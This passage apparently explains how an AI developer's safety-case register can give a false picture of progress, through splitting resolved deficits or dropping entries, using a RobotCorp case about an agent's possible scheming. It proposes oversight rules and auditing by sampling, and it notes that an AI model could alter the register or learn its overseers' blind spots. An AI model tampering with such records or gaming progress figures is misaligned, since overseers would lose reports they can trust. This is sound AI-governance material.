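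Totals can mislead even when every entry in the register is accurate. Suppose a team has resolved ten of its 20 deficits. If it splits each resolved deficit into three, the register shows 30 resolved out of 40, and the success rate rises from 50% to 75% without any more safety work. Removing entries can also make progress look greater than it is. RobotCorp's team plans to drop the argument that the agent lacks the ability to scheme. This is sensible because the argument is weak, but it would cut the register from 18 defeaters to seven and the number rated high from six to three. A reader who saw only the totals might think the team had resolved 11 problems.

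Several rules would make this harder. The team should keep removed entries and the reasons for removing them, as RobotCorp did with the assumption it withdrew. Anyone who lowers a severity rating should have to sign and explain the change. Managers should ask about the most serious open deficits and how long they have been open, and pay little attention to the share of deficits resolved. People outside the team should be able to add entries that the team can't delete. The AI model should have no access to the register, because it could alter the entries or learn from them what its overseers don't know.

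Outside auditors can check whether the team has closed entries properly. If a register has 100 closed entries and the team closed ten of them without good reason, an auditor who examines 20 at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. This check takes little work, but it can't reveal deficits the team never wrote down. The auditor has to find those in other ways, such as comparing the register with test logs and incident reports and asking staff in private which doubts are missing.
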